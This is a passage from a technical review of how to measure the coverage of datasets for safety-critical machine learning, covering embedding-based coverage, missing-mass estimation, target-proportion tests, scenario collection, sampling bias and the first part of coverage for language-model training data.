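| Geometric diversity of VGG-16 embeddings | 30 |

Chance alone would produce about one. Surprise coverage had a nearly perfect correlation in *TEASMA* and none in the equal-size study, so the size of the test sets probably explains most of the *TEASMA* result. The equal-size study did not include input distribution coverage, whose correlation of 0.99 needs the same check. Even with test sets of varying sizes, Abbasishahkoo and colleagues were off by 18 percentage points on average when they used input distribution coverage to predict the share of faults found. The error was 9 points when they used a measure of how well the tests expose deliberately damaged copies of the network.

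Geometric diversity increases as a set's embeddings spread in more directions. Its correlations with faults were consistent but modest, between 0.25 and 0.39 in four of the six pairings. The comparison may favour it, because the researchers used VGG-16 embeddings both to measure it and to group the misclassified images. They checked for this bias in two pairings by grouping all the test images in the same way. Test sets that reached more of these groups did not contain more faults, which makes the bias less likely but does not rule it out.

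The newest results, on language models, come from *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven coverage criteria on five transformer models. Inputs that caused errors raised coverage by only 0.32% more than inputs with added noise. The criteria were better at ranking test sets by variety, and did so correctly in 26 of 33 settings on one measure and in 30 on another. High neuron coverage may therefore be weak evidence that tests are varied, but it is not evidence that they would find faults.

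### When the encoder has the same gap as the data

A more basic problem with feature-space coverage is circularity. If engineers train the encoder on the dataset they are checking, the encoder may give inputs from a missing condition nearly the same features as inputs from a familiar one, and the measure won't show the gap.

SMIRK's training set, which contains only adults, shows how this could happen. A pedestrian's height in the image is proportional to real height divided by distance, so a 1.2-metre child at 20 metres looks as tall as a 1.8-metre adult at 30 metres ($1.2/20 = 1.8/30$). The child's feet are lower in the image because the child is closer. But among adults of similar height, image height and foot position both vary with distance, so an encoder can represent both with a single number for distance. It may then give the child at 20 metres nearly the same embedding as the adult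 at 30. If the training set has adults at every distance, the child falls in a filled combination and no gap appears.

The coverage target is also circular, because it is derived from the data it is meant to assess. Training a variational autoencoder spreads the embeddings over the bell curves regardless of what the images leave out, so a dataset without children can still fill most of the combinations. A domain defined from recorded flight data has the same defect.

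Filtering out unfamiliar inputs does not fix the score. If the filter accepts an image of a child, the encoder may still place it among images of adults. If the filter rejects the image, it isn't counted in the score. Reviewers should look at the rejected images, because a group of children among them would reveal a gap in coverage that the score doesn't show.

Coverage measured in the detector's own embedding can look good exactly where the detector fails. When the detector misses a child, its later layers may represent the scene much like an empty road, which is a familiar input. The score also depends on the network. Mani and colleagues show one classifier that spreads the test images widely and another that packs the same images around the centre of each class. Retraining a detector could therefore change a dataset's coverage even when the data stay the same. Goldman and Tsotsos similarly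 object that a high neuron coverage score may only mean that the test data share the training set's biases.

### Ways to expose the gap

Developers can train the encoder on a wider collection than the dataset they are checking. *WiCompass* (2026) does this for radar systems that recognise body poses. It compares a radar dataset with a larger set of motion-capture recordings, in a learned space of poses, to find poses that the radar dataset lacks. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) trains one encoder on both simulated and recorded traffic scenarios to check whether the simulated ones cover the recorded ones.

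For SMIRK, an encoder trained on a collection with pedestrians of all ages would be more likely to separate height from distance. The collection would also include children in places where the training set has none. But it has gaps of its own, and comparing the two datasets can't reveal a condition missing from both. If the collection consists of real photographs, the encoder may also separate them from SMIRK's simulated images by style, making everything in the collection look like a gap in the training set. The driving framework's proposal to check only regions where recorded scenarios are dense enough could exclude rare dangers.

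Another option is to use several encoders and count a region as covered only if they all agree. Encoders trained with different seeds may treat an unfamiliar image differently, as D'Amour and colleagues' classifiers did with pixelated images, and their disagreement would be a warning. This works poorly when the encoders all fail to learn the same distinction. If they were all trained on images of the same adults, nothing in their training required them to separate height from distance, and they could agree on the wrong answer.

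The most practical remedy is to combine embeddings with named factors. In *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation*, Hashemi, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) labelled images by conditions such as day or night, using a vision-language model, which matches images to written descriptions. They then grouped the images into six clusters using embeddings from an example of the kind of model under test. If most images with a given condition fall in one cluster, that condition probably affects how the model processes them.

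One of their test sets had 1,000 driving images taken by day and 100 taken at night. The vision-language model identified the night images with 98% precision and recall, and 81% of the images it labelled as night fell in a single cluster. Rain came next, at 50%. Lighting did turn out to matter:

| Detector's training images | Score by day | Score at night |
|---|---|---|
| Day only | 0.526 | 0.354 |
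| Day and night | 0.517 | 0.411 |

A perfect detector would score 1. The embedding also kept night and day images apart. The radius needed to enclose 20 neighbours of a night image was 0.334, and adding the 1,000 day images did not reduce it. An encoder therefore does not always merge a rare condition with a common one.

The method was less accurate for rain and snow, and somebody still has to name each condition. Hashemi and colleagues add that an embedding of a whole image captures broad changes better than the fine details that object detection needs. A distant pedestrian 20 pixels wide and 45 tall covers only 0.25% of a SMIRK image, so replacing an adult with a child might barely change the embedding. But a search for the label "child" should find no training images, revealing the gap immediately. Named factors are the surest way to find gaps that someone has thought of, and embeddings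 are more useful for finding others.

### The four test cases

*Near-duplicates* barely affect manifold combination coverage, for the same reason as with named cells, but they can make measures based on neuron outputs misleading. Kim and colleagues made 10,000 noisy copies of 100 random images, and the average pattern of neuron outputs was almost the same as for 10,000 different original images.

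Feature-space coverage has an advantage over cells and combinations of named factors when nobody listed fog as a factor. It can reveal that fog is missing from the training data if the encoder represents fog and the reference collection contains it. An encoder trained only on clear days can't be relied on to represent fog, and neuron coverage does not specifically indicate that fog is missing.

*Wrong labels* do not affect either kind of measure, because both use only the images. Calculating feature-space coverage separately for each label could expose the mislabelled images of men in dark clothes, but only if the encoder represents clothing.

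Both are likely to miss *the child running into the road*. Even if the encoder gives the scene its own combination, leaving that combination empty lowers the score by only 0.015 percentage points.

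## Coverage by probability and the estimation of what was never seen

Counting cells or combinations gives every region the same weight, whether the system will meet it every minute or once in ten years. Coverage by probability weights each region by how often it occurs in use. If $p_k$ is the probability that an input in use is of kind $k$, the coverage of a dataset $D$ is

$$C(D) = \sum_{k \in D} p_k = 1 - M$$

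where $M$ is the missing mass, the probability that the next input is of a kind absent from the dataset.

The earlier dataset of dry days and rainy nights covers two of the four combinations of lighting and weather, or 50%. Developers expect those two combinations to make up 75% of inputs in use, so its coverage by probability is 75%. Weighting by frequency can also hide a dangerous gap, since a dataset that lacks only the child running into the road still scores 99.99%.

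In return, developers get an upper limit on the overall failure rate. Even if a component fails on every input of a missing kind, its failure rate is at most the missing mass $M$ plus its failure rate on the kinds in the data. If $M$ is 1% and the failure rate on kinds in the data is 0.1%, the component fails on at most about 1.1% of all inputs.

Nobody knows the true probabilities $p_k$. Developers can assume a set of target proportions and compare the dataset with them, or they can estimate the missing mass from the data alone.

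### Comparing a dataset with target proportions

A goodness-of-fit test checks whether a sample could plausibly have come from a given distribution. The most common one, the chi-squared test, sorts $n$ records into bins and compares the count $O_i$ in each bin with the expected count $np_i$:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_i \frac{(O_i - np_i)^2}{np_i}$$

With four bins, a fair random sample gives a value above 7.8 only 5% of the time, so engineers usually reject a dataset that exceeds it. Cramér's V, in the form used for this comparison, removes the effect of sample size: $V = \sqrt{\chi^2/n}$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the target shares $p_i$ with the dataset's shares $q_i$ in another way:

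$$D_{KL} = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

All three are zero for a perfect match. The three small datasets from the argument about safe behaviour show how they differ. Developers expected 30 images of dry days, 10 of rainy days, 10 of dry nights and 30 of rainy nights:

| Dataset | Chi-squared | Cramér's V | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (40, 0, 0, 40) | 26.7 | 0.58 | 2.72 |
| B (20, 20, 20, 20) | 26.7 | 0.58 | 0.13 |
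| C (30, 10, 10, 30) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Chi-squared and V give A and B the same score, although A has no images for a quarter of the inputs in use. The divergence separates them because it grows without limit as the share of a needed bin approaches zero. For an empty bin it would be infinite, so engineers replace the zero with a tiny share called a floor. The table uses a floor of one in a million, but with one in a billion, A's divergence would be 4.45. The divergence of any dataset with empty bins therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice of floor.

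### Relative altitude in the collision-avoidance data

*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, published in August 2026, applies these measures to 1.97 million simulation records from VerticalCAS, the system whose filled cells Stefani and colleagues had counted earlier that year. The researchers gave each factor 100 bins and a target distribution:

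| Factor | Target | Range spanned | Bins filled | Divergence | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude | bell curve | 92.96% | 89.65% | 1.0382 (fail) | 0.1682 (good) |
| Own vertical rate | bell curve | 87.80% | 64.35% | 1.5507 (fail) | 0.2357 (moderate) |
| Time to closest approach | uniform | 374.85% | 100% | 0.0002 (excellent) | 0.0013 (excellent) |

The time range exceeds 100% because the recordings extend far beyond the 40 seconds in the domain. The researchers proposed the rating bands themselves. A divergence of 0.5 or more fails, as does a V of 0.4 or more.

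The altitude records fill nearly all the bins, but in the wrong proportions. Most lie within 500 feet of the intruder's altitude, whereas the target spreads across 2,800 feet in each direction. The records fail on the divergence but score "good" on V. The researchers attribute the disagreement to empty bins, which inflate the divergence. With their floor of one in a million, an empty bin with a target share of 0.1% adds $0.001 \times \ln 1000 \approx 0.007$, and a floor of one in a billion would double that. But about seven of the ten or so empty bins must lie beyond the highest and lowest recorded altitudes, where a bell curve would put few records. In the researchers' own breakdown, most of the divergence comes from bins nearer the intruder's altitude, between a few hundred and 2,000 feet away.

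A more likely cause is the scale of V. The study's formula divides chi-squared by the number of records, but its discussion describes also dividing by the degrees of freedom (99 for 100 bins). The published values appear to follow the second version. When two distributions are close, the divergence is roughly $V^2/2$. For the distance to the intruder in the horizontal version of the system, the published V of 0.0212 would give a divergence of about 0.0002, but the published divergence is 0.0236, about a hundred times larger. Without the extra division, the V for relative altitude is $0.1682 \times \sqrt{99} \approx 1.67$, which clearly fails, so the two measures agree.

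Both measures can still miss a rare danger. If a dataset lacks only the running child, V is 0.01 and the divergence is about 0.0004, both of which rate as "excellent". The researchers guard against such gaps by requiring a record in every bin before they consider the proportions, which works if the scene has its own bin. But they compare one factor at a time. Datasets A, B and C are all half day and half night, and half dry and half rainy, as expected in use, so all three would get perfect scores. A later check for missing combinations would reject A but accept B, even though rainy days are twice as common in B as they should be.

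The chi-squared test itself, which EASA names, rejected every factor. This happens with any large dataset, because $\chi^2 = nV^2$ grows with the number of records. Suppose the target is half day and half night, and 50.1% of the images show day. With 10,000 images, chi-squared is 0.04, far below the limit of 3.8 for two bins. With 1.97 million, it is 7.9, and the test rejects a dataset whose deviation is too small to matter. The test also assumes independent records, but successive records from one simulated flight are nearly identical, so 1.97 million overstates the amount of evidence.

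The targets were assumptions based on expert judgement. The researchers acknowledge that the bell curve for altitude may be too broad, because real encounters concentrate at small altitude differences. The near-perfect score for time to closest approach is no more informative, because a countdown recorded at fixed intervals yields the same number of records for every second, whatever the traffic. The scores would be evidence about real flights only if the targets came from surveillance data, which the researchers suggest as a next step.

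### The Good–Turing estimate

Developers can estimate the missing mass without a target distribution. According to *The Missing Mass Problem* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2011), Alan Turing devised the method while working on the Enigma cipher. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953.

The chance that $n$ independent records all miss kind $k$ is $(1-p_k)^n$. The expected missing mass is therefore

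$$E[M_n] = \sum_k p_k (1-p_k)^n$$

The chance of seeing kind $k$ exactly once is $n p_k (1-p_k)^{n-1}$. If $N_1$ is the number of kinds seen exactly once, adding up these chances and dividing by $n$ gives

$$\frac{E[N_1]}{n} = \sum_k p_k (1-p_k)^{n-1} = E[M_{n-1}]$$

The number of kinds seen once, divided by the sample size, therefore estimates the missing mass. Strictly, it estimates the missing mass for a sample with one record fewer, but *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) notes that this bias shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. Intuitively, the estimate works because if a developer sets aside one record at a time, its kind is missing from the rest only if it was the sole record of that kind.

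Suppose a team sorts 1,000 driving scenes into kinds:

| Times seen | Kinds | Scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 12 | 12 |
| Twice | 7 | 14 |
| Three times or more | 21 | 974 |

The estimated missing mass is $12/1000 = 1.2\%$, so the estimated coverage is 98.8%. The team can expect about one new kind in the next 83 scenes. Engineers often plot the number of kinds found against the amount of data and stop collecting when the curve flattens, which they call saturation. The slope of that curve is the missing mass.

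The estimate is uncertain in small samples. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) shows that, in a sample of size $n$, the chance that the missing mass exceeds its expected value by at least $\varepsilon$ is at most $e^{-\varepsilon^2 n}$. With 1,000 scenes, the chance of an excess of 5.5 percentage points or more is at most 5%. Reducing that margin to 0.1 points at the same probability takes about three million scenes. The bound holds for every distribution, so the typical error is smaller.

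Near-duplicates invalidate the estimate of missing mass. If developers add nine copies of every image, no kind occurs only once, and the estimate drops to zero. Neighbouring video frames have the same effect.

### The rule of three

A simpler calculation applies to a single kind that has never appeared. If its probability is $p$, the chance of missing it in $n$ independent records is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest $p$ that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

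$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a team records 1,000 scenes without an ambulance, it can be 95% confident that ambulances appear in fewer than three scenes in a thousand. To have the same confidence that they appear in fewer than one scene in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 scenes without one.

The same rule applies to failures. Goldman and Tsotsos cite a limit for road vehicles of $10^{-8}$ failures per driving hour. Showing that a vehicle meets this limit by driving alone would take about 300 million hours without a failure.

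### When to stop collecting driving scenarios

Simulated tests of automated cars often start from a catalogue of scenario types, such as a lane change or another car cutting in. In *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) ask when developers can stop looking for new types. They treat this as the coupon collector's problem, which is to work out how many random picture cards someone must buy to complete a set.

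Developers sort their recorded scenarios into types and calculate how often each occurs. They add an imaginary undiscovered type with a chosen probability, scale the other probabilities down so the total is still 1, and simulate random draws until every type has appeared. After many simulations, they find the number of draws that was enough in 95% or 99% of them. If they have already collected more scenarios than that without finding a new type, they can stop collecting.

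In one test, an invented motorway dataset had 50,000 scenarios of 45 types. For an undiscovered type with a probability of one in 10,000, the method required 46,561 scenarios at 99% confidence, so the developers could stop collecting scenarios. For a probability of one in 100,000, it required 512,982, so they had to continue.

The simulation adds little to the rule of three. For an undiscovered type with a probability of one in 1,000, it required 2,991 scenarios at 95% confidence with 15 known types and 3,001 with 45, while the formula gives 2,995. It required far more, 46,007, for a city dataset with known types as rare as one in 10,000, because it runs until those types have appeared too. But the developers already have examples of them, so only the undiscovered type should matter.

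Hauer and colleagues stress that more recording may not capture the missing type of scenario. For example, driving further in flat country is unlikely to reveal scenarios that occur in the mountains. The rule also assumes that the scenarios are independent and that developers can tell when a new type has appeared.

The second assumption can fail when software defines the types. Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, trained an autoencoder to sort motorway scenarios into a fixed number of categories, then applied the coupon-collector method. They found a trade-off between the quality of the categories and the amount of data required. Because the autoencoder assigns every scenario to the nearest category, however distant, a scenario unlike anything in the catalogue counts as a familiar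 one. Developers therefore learn nothing by waiting for a new category to appear.

*Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of scenario coverage that help expose this problem. Type I coverage measures whether the collected scenarios include every relevant aspect of the ODD. Type II coverage measures whether the catalogue of scenario categories accounts for everything in the recordings.

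For type I, engineers attach tags to scenarios, such as "truck" or "slower vehicle". If $N(L,C)$ is the number of scenarios in category $C$ with tag $L$, and they want at least $n$ of each, the coverage is

$$\frac{1}{n\,|\mathcal{L}|\,|\mathcal{C}|}\sum_{L}\sum_{C}\min\big(n, N(L,C)\big)$$

where $|\mathcal{L}|$ and $|\mathcal{C}|$ are the numbers of tags and categories. De Gelder and colleagues extracted over 200,000 scenarios from drone footage of German motorways and used ten categories and 18 tags. Coverage was 100% for $n = 10$, as the rarest pair occurred 12 times. None of the tags described weather or lighting, however, so the score would have been the same if every recording came from a sunny afternoon.

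Type II coverage was lower, with only about 75% of the recorded moments belonging to any scenario. In the rest, there was either no other vehicle nearby or none that fitted a category. Adding a category for "no leading vehicle" would raise the figure to 100%. So would replacing the catalogue with two categories, "motorway" and "other road", so de Gelder and colleagues warn that a full score can still leave out important information. A low score is more useful, because developers are not ready to estimate how many categories they have yet to see if a quarter of the recorded time fits none of the existing ones.

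### Why many rare kinds defeat the estimates

Suppose that 99% of scenes are of common kinds and the other 1% are spread over 100,000 rare kinds, each with a probability of one in ten million. After 30,000 scenes, the rule of three puts an upper limit of one in 10,000 on the probability of any single unseen kind. It does not limit the total probability of all unseen kinds, which is still nearly 1%.

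The Good–Turing estimate handles this case correctly. About 300 of the 30,000 scenes are of rare kinds, nearly all seen once, so the estimate is close to 1%. But the team can do little to reduce the missing mass. After a million scenes it is still about 0.9%, and halving it takes nearly seven million. The estimate also doesn't show what the missing kinds are or whether they are dangerous.

The estimate is less accurate when only one rare kind of scene could be missing. Suppose a team records 1,000 scenes and sees every kind many times except a running child, which occurs in one scene in 10,000. There is a 90% chance that no child appears, in which case the estimate is zero although the true missing mass is one in 10,000. There is a 9% chance that a child appears once, in which case the estimate is one in 1,000 although nothing is missing. These errors cancel out on average over many such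 datasets, but the estimate is wrong for nearly every one of them.

*On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) proves that no method can estimate the missing mass to within a given percentage of its true value for every distribution. Good–Turing can do so when there are many rare kinds, with probabilities that roughly follow a power law, but it fails when probabilities fall off quickly. Absolute error would hide this failure. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) points out that even a constant guess of zero appears more accurate by that measure as data accumulate, because the missing mass shrinks. In safety work, the difference between one in a thousand and one in a million matters even though both are close to zero.

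### Whether image datasets can support error estimates

All these calculations assume that the records are a random sample of what the system will meet. Goldman and Tsotsos argue that image datasets are almost never random samples, and that accuracy measured on them says little about accuracy in use. Dataset builders typically choose a list of classes, decide how many images they want of each and fill the list from search engines or their own photographs. Survey researchers call this quota sampling. It gives reliable results only under four conditions:

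- The groups account for how likely each image is to be chosen.
- Selection within each group is close to random.
- The true size of each group is known from a reliable outside source.
- Images that could never have been chosen resemble those that could.

Their mathematical argument uses a formula for the mean squared error of the measured accuracy. For $n$ images from a population of $N$,

$$\text{MSE} = E[\rho^2] \times \frac{N-1}{n}\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right) \times \sigma^2$$

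Here $\sigma^2$ measures how much correctness varies between images and is at most 1/4, and $\rho$ is the correlation between whether an image is in the sample and whether the model gets it right. The correlation is positive, for example, if easy images are more likely to be chosen. If $\rho^2$ averages 0.01, getting the error down to five percentage points requires sampling half the population, or $5 \times 10^{19}$ images if there are $10^{20}$ possible images. In the worst case, the formula gives no useful limit on the error, however large the sample.

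The calculation with $\rho^2 = 0.01$ does not apply to real datasets. Goldman and Tsotsos also give an upper limit of $n/(N-n)$ on the average $\rho^2$ for samples smaller than half the population. Under this limit, the average cannot reach 0.01 when the sample is less than about 1% of the population. Real datasets are far smaller than that, so a team cannot use the figure of $5 \times 10^{19}$ to decide how many images it needs.

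Even a much smaller correlation, four in a billion, produces an error of two percentage points with a million images from a population of $10^{20}$. In other words, if the chosen images are two points easier than those in use, the measured accuracy is two points too high, whatever the size of the population. Goldman and Tsotsos are therefore right that collecting more images in the same way does not help. But the reason is how the images are selected, not the enormous number of possible images, since the accuracy of an estimate from a random sample hardly depends on the population's size.

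The size of the bias in practice is an empirical question. Goldman and Tsotsos cite classifiers that did much worse on new test sets, even though these were collected by the same process as the originals. They also cite a non-random survey of 250,000 people that was only as accurate as a random sample of ten. This is good evidence that a test set from the internet cannot support a claim about a rare failure, but it does not rule out that another kind of test set could.

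### Sampling from a fixed stream

One reply is to sample at random from the images that a system's own sensors produce. Goldman and Tsotsos accept this for a hospital that keeps every X-ray taken over a year, if X-rays change little from year to year. If a model misreads 1% of 10,000 randomly chosen X-rays, the 95% margin of error is about 0.2 percentage points, however many X-rays are possible. Developers of a driving system could likewise sample random moments from all of a test fleet's journeys.

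A random sample also includes factors that nobody listed, in roughly their true proportions. If 2% of a fleet's driving takes place in fog, about 2% of the sampled images will show fog. But the result applies only to the population sampled, such as one fleet on its usual roads or one hospital in a given year, and each extension beyond it needs a further assumption. Random sampling also does not correct wrong labels. If every image of a man in dark clothes is labelled "empty road", a detector that misses him will be scored as correct.

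### Reweighting a biased sample

Developers who cannot sample at random can measure accuracy separately in each group and then weight the groups by their shares in use. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and reports 94% accuracy. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and reports 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, and with those weights both testers get the same answer:

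$$\tfrac{4}{7}\times 95\% + \tfrac{3}{7}\times 85\% \approx 90.7\%$$

The correction makes the estimate less precise. The first tester's 100 dogs now count for three sevenths of the result, which raises the standard error to about 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for a sample of 1,000 in the right proportions. The tester's 1,000 images give only about as much precision as 320 in the right proportions would.

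Goldman and Tsotsos object that reweighting cannot remove bias within a group, and that no census of images exists to supply the weights. The first objection is sound, because if all the dog photographs are studio portraits, no weighting will make them resemble dogs in the street. The second is too strong for factors such as rain or darkness, whose approximate shares can be estimated from weather records and traffic counts. Reweighting also needs images in every group, so it could not correct a dataset with no images of rainy days.

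The weights also have to match how often each animal appears in front of the camera. Wiesbrock takes the ratio of cats to dogs from the number of animals in Germany, but people walk their dogs, while many cats stay indoors. If a street camera records three dogs for every cat, the accuracy is 87.5%.

### Probabilistic models of the operating domain

Wiesbrock's larger proposal, from September 2026, is to write down these shares for the whole ODD. A *probabilistically extended ontology*, or PEON, divides the domain into classes of situation and gives each class a probability. Listing the probability of every combination is impractical, so engineers specify how often each value of a factor occurs and describe the main dependencies, such as fewer pedestrians on rainy days. Software then completes the model as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each factor's probabilities can depend on other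 factors.

The dependencies between factors are essential because datasets A, B and C have the same share of each single factor. We can identify C as the right target only if we also specify that rain falls mostly at night.

Engineers can use the model to draw test cases in realistic proportions, reweight old test results and work out when to stop testing. Suppose the permitted failure rate is $p_0$ and the developers expect the true rate $p$ to be half that. The number of random tests they need is

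$$n \ge \left(\frac{a\,s + b\,s_0}{p_0 - p}\right)^2$$

where $s = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$ and $s_0 = \sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}$ measure how much single test results vary at the two rates. The multipliers $a$ and $b$ are points on a standard bell curve that depend on the accepted chances of the two possible wrong conclusions (1.645 for a chance of 5%). For SMIRK's limit of 7% missed pedestrians, with both chances at 5%, this comes to 426 tests. For a limit of one in 10,000, it comes to about 315,000.

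Wiesbrock advises dividing classes until the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each one, but admits that developers can hardly do this systematically. A uniform failure rate within each class is a statistical form of the premise that inputs in a region are alike. If this held exactly, it would also answer the objection about bias within groups, because it would not matter which images of a class the testers picked. Wiesbrock reports that in earlier experiments even rough probability models did significantly better than choosing tests by combinations. But the proportions in these models remain assumptions until someone checks them against records from the real environment.

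### Real proportions and dangerous cases

A test set in realistic proportions contains very few dangerous scenes. Under SMIRK's 7% limit, developers need 127 independent images of each combination, including running children. If running children appear in one of every 10,000 images, a proportional test set would need about 1.27 million images to include 127 of them. Developers can instead collect the 127 directly, report the result for that scene separately, and use weights to calculate the overall failure rate.

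Reporting results separately for each group also prevents an acceptable average from hiding a high error rate in one group. In an example from Wiesbrock, the limit for missing a person on a railway track is one in 100 million cases. A system misses people with light skin once in ten billion cases and people with dark skin twice in 100 million. If both groups are equally common, the average is almost exactly at the limit, although the rate for people with dark skin is twice the limit. Testers therefore need enough cases from each group, whatever its share of the population.

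Applying weights afterwards does not help with training data, because the proportions affect what the component learns. Wiesbrock argues that training and test data need the same proportions because unbalanced training data cause systematic errors. This is doubtful for rare dangers. Yildiz and colleagues note that many severe traffic conflicts are scarce in driving data because they are scarce in reality. A perfectly representative training set would therefore contain the fewest examples of some of the situations where errors do the most harm.

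Difficult scenes may also need more examples than easy ones. Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025), in *What Did I Learn?*, build this into a score for how competent a trained driving system should be in a given scene:

$$\text{competence} = \frac{\min(n, c)}{n} \times (1 - \text{complexity})$$

Here $c$ is the number of similar scenes in the training data and $n$ is the number considered enough. Complexity runs from 0 to 1 and depends on the variety of things in the scene, the obstacles on the road, and the speed and closeness of other road users. If $n$ is 1,000 and developers want a competence of 0.4, a scene with complexity 0.2 needs 500 examples and one with complexity 0.5 needs 800. No amount of data can bring a scene with complexity 0.7 up to 0.4, which is a flaw if the aim is to decide how much to collect. Braat and colleagues report that the score correlates with a trained planner's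 performance, though scene difficulty alone could produce such a correlation.

Adding extra dangerous scenes to the training data can cause false alarms. Suppose that half of a detector's training images contain a pedestrian, compared with 1% in use, and that the detector gives an ambiguous shape a confidence of 50%. If that confidence is accurate for the training mix, only about 1% of such shapes are pedestrians in use. A confidence threshold chosen on images with the training proportions would make the car brake for far too many shadows and signposts, which is the second of SMIRK's two hazards. Developers who oversample pedestrians should therefore choose the threshold on validation images with realistic proportions, or first correct the scores for the difference in proportions.

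## Coverage when the input is open-ended text

SMIRK's developers could list the conditions in which their car had to brake, but nobody has such a list for a language model, a network that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. People enter contracts, poems, computer code and health questions into the same general-purpose assistant, in many languages and sometimes all in one conversation.

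### Why the earlier measures do not fit

Cell and combination coverage both require a set of factors, and engineers have not agreed on one for text. They could use topic, language, length and the user's purpose, but two requests can match on all four and still need opposite answers because one contains the word "not". A general assistant also has no ODD, because its developer may forbid certain uses but does not state the conditions in which it should work. Engineers can still calculate how far a new request lies from the training data, but without an ODD they have no target region over which to find the largest such distance.

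The data are also too large to inspect by hand. *NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) studies nanochat, a family of small language models trained on about 97 million web documents. A reviewer who read one document a minute, day and night, would need about 185 years to finish. Nanochat's data are at least public, but many developers do not disclose theirs.

Training also happens in stages that use different data. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token of general text. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set, such as example conversations. Many finish with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program rewards good attempts. The open model OLMo 3 has three published training mixes, which *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) had to combine to count words. A subject can be common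 in pretraining text and absent from the fine-tuning examples, so anyone reporting coverage has to specify the stage.

### Taxonomies of topics, tasks and languages

The closest substitute for cell coverage is taxonomy coverage. A taxonomy is a list of categories, such as topics, tasks or languages, and people or another language model assign each text to its category. Taxonomy coverage is the share of categories with at least a required number of examples.

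As with cells, the score depends on how finely the list divides the domain. Separate lists of 20 kinds of harmful request, 10 tasks and 50 languages have 80 entries in total. A dataset can cover all 80 without containing a single request in Swahili for help with a cyberattack. Combining one entry from each list gives 10,000 possible cells, and a dataset of 5,000 examples can fill at most half of them.

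*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a safety-training set with three public collections of harmful requests. Categories that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts together made up 14% of those prompts, but 39% of the test prompts. Malware and cyberattacks, for example, made up 2.1% of the training prompts and 11.8% of the test prompts. A training method that introduces examples in stages cut the rate of harmful responses in that category from 24.2% to 3.8%, so how developers use their examples can matter as well as how many they have.

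Safety varies between categories. In the safety-alignment tests of *aiXamine* (2026), the average gap between a model's best and worst category was 16.8 points. Grok 3 scored above 90 in two categories of one test and below 70 in three others. The study compares this pattern to overfitting, with models learning to refuse familiar risks but not new ones. The pattern is consistent with thin coverage of some categories, but test scores alone cannot confirm that coverage was thin.

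### How often a concept appears

Researchers can avoid building a complete taxonomy by starting from the concepts in a test and counting how often each one occurs in the pretraining data. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, did this for models that connect images with text. They collected 4,029 concepts, such as "goldfish" and "brushing teeth", from 27 test tasks. In each of five training datasets, they searched the captions for the concept's words, ran an image-tagging model on the pictures and counted the examples where both methods found the concept. They then compared these counts with the performance of 34 models and found a roughly logarithmic relationship:

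$$\text{performance} \approx a + b \log_{10} n$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples that contain the concept, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the task. Every tenfold increase in $n$ adds $b$ points of accuracy. If $b$ is 10, raising accuracy on a concept from 40% to 70% takes a thousand times as many examples.

Common concepts may also have more training images that closely resemble the test images, which could explain the pattern. To check, Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million examples most similar to the test images from a dataset of 200 million, repeated the analysis with models trained on the rest, and found that frequency still predicted performance.

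Gu and colleagues ran a similar test on language models. They took questions from two standard collections, searched nanochat's training data for documents containing each answer, and used another language model to check that each document answered the question rather than just mentioning the answer in passing. They found answers to 66% of the questions in one collection and 71% in the other. The larger models were more than twice as accurate on questions whose answers were found in more than 50 documents as on those whose answers were found in one to five. The smallest models, with 561 million parameters, got almost every question wrong, however many documents contained the answer.

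Even when the answer was in the training data, the best models gave it exactly for only 25% of the questions from the first collection. When the search found no answer, a slightly smaller model was right about 1% of the time. A missing answer therefore predicts failure much more reliably than a found one predicts success. Developers can partly compensate when the system runs by adding a passage with the answer to the prompt, which raised the smaller model's score on the first collection from 20% to 47%.

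Most concepts are rare in training text. *LMEnt* (2025) describes a pretraining corpus that mentions 7.3 million people, places and other named things. About 13,000 of them have more than 1,000 hyperlinks each, while about 3.2 million have between one and ten.

It is also unclear which words to count. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* measures how well a simple formula can recover relations between pairs of things from OLMo 3's internal numbers. Success correlated with how often the second item in each pair appeared in the data (0.57), but only weakly with how often the first did (0.14). The counts included only literal names, not nicknames.

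Frequency in the training data can also cause errors. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) tested a model early in its training on questions such as which of two countries is larger. The model's choices depended mainly on how often each name appeared in the data. Adding text about one country may therefore change the model's answers about that country's size, even if the text contains no facts about size.

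### Diversity scores

A diversity score needs neither categories nor concepts. Developers turn each text into an embedding and measure how widely the embeddings differ in direction. For $n$ texts with embeddings $e_1, \dots, e_n$, a simple version is

$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

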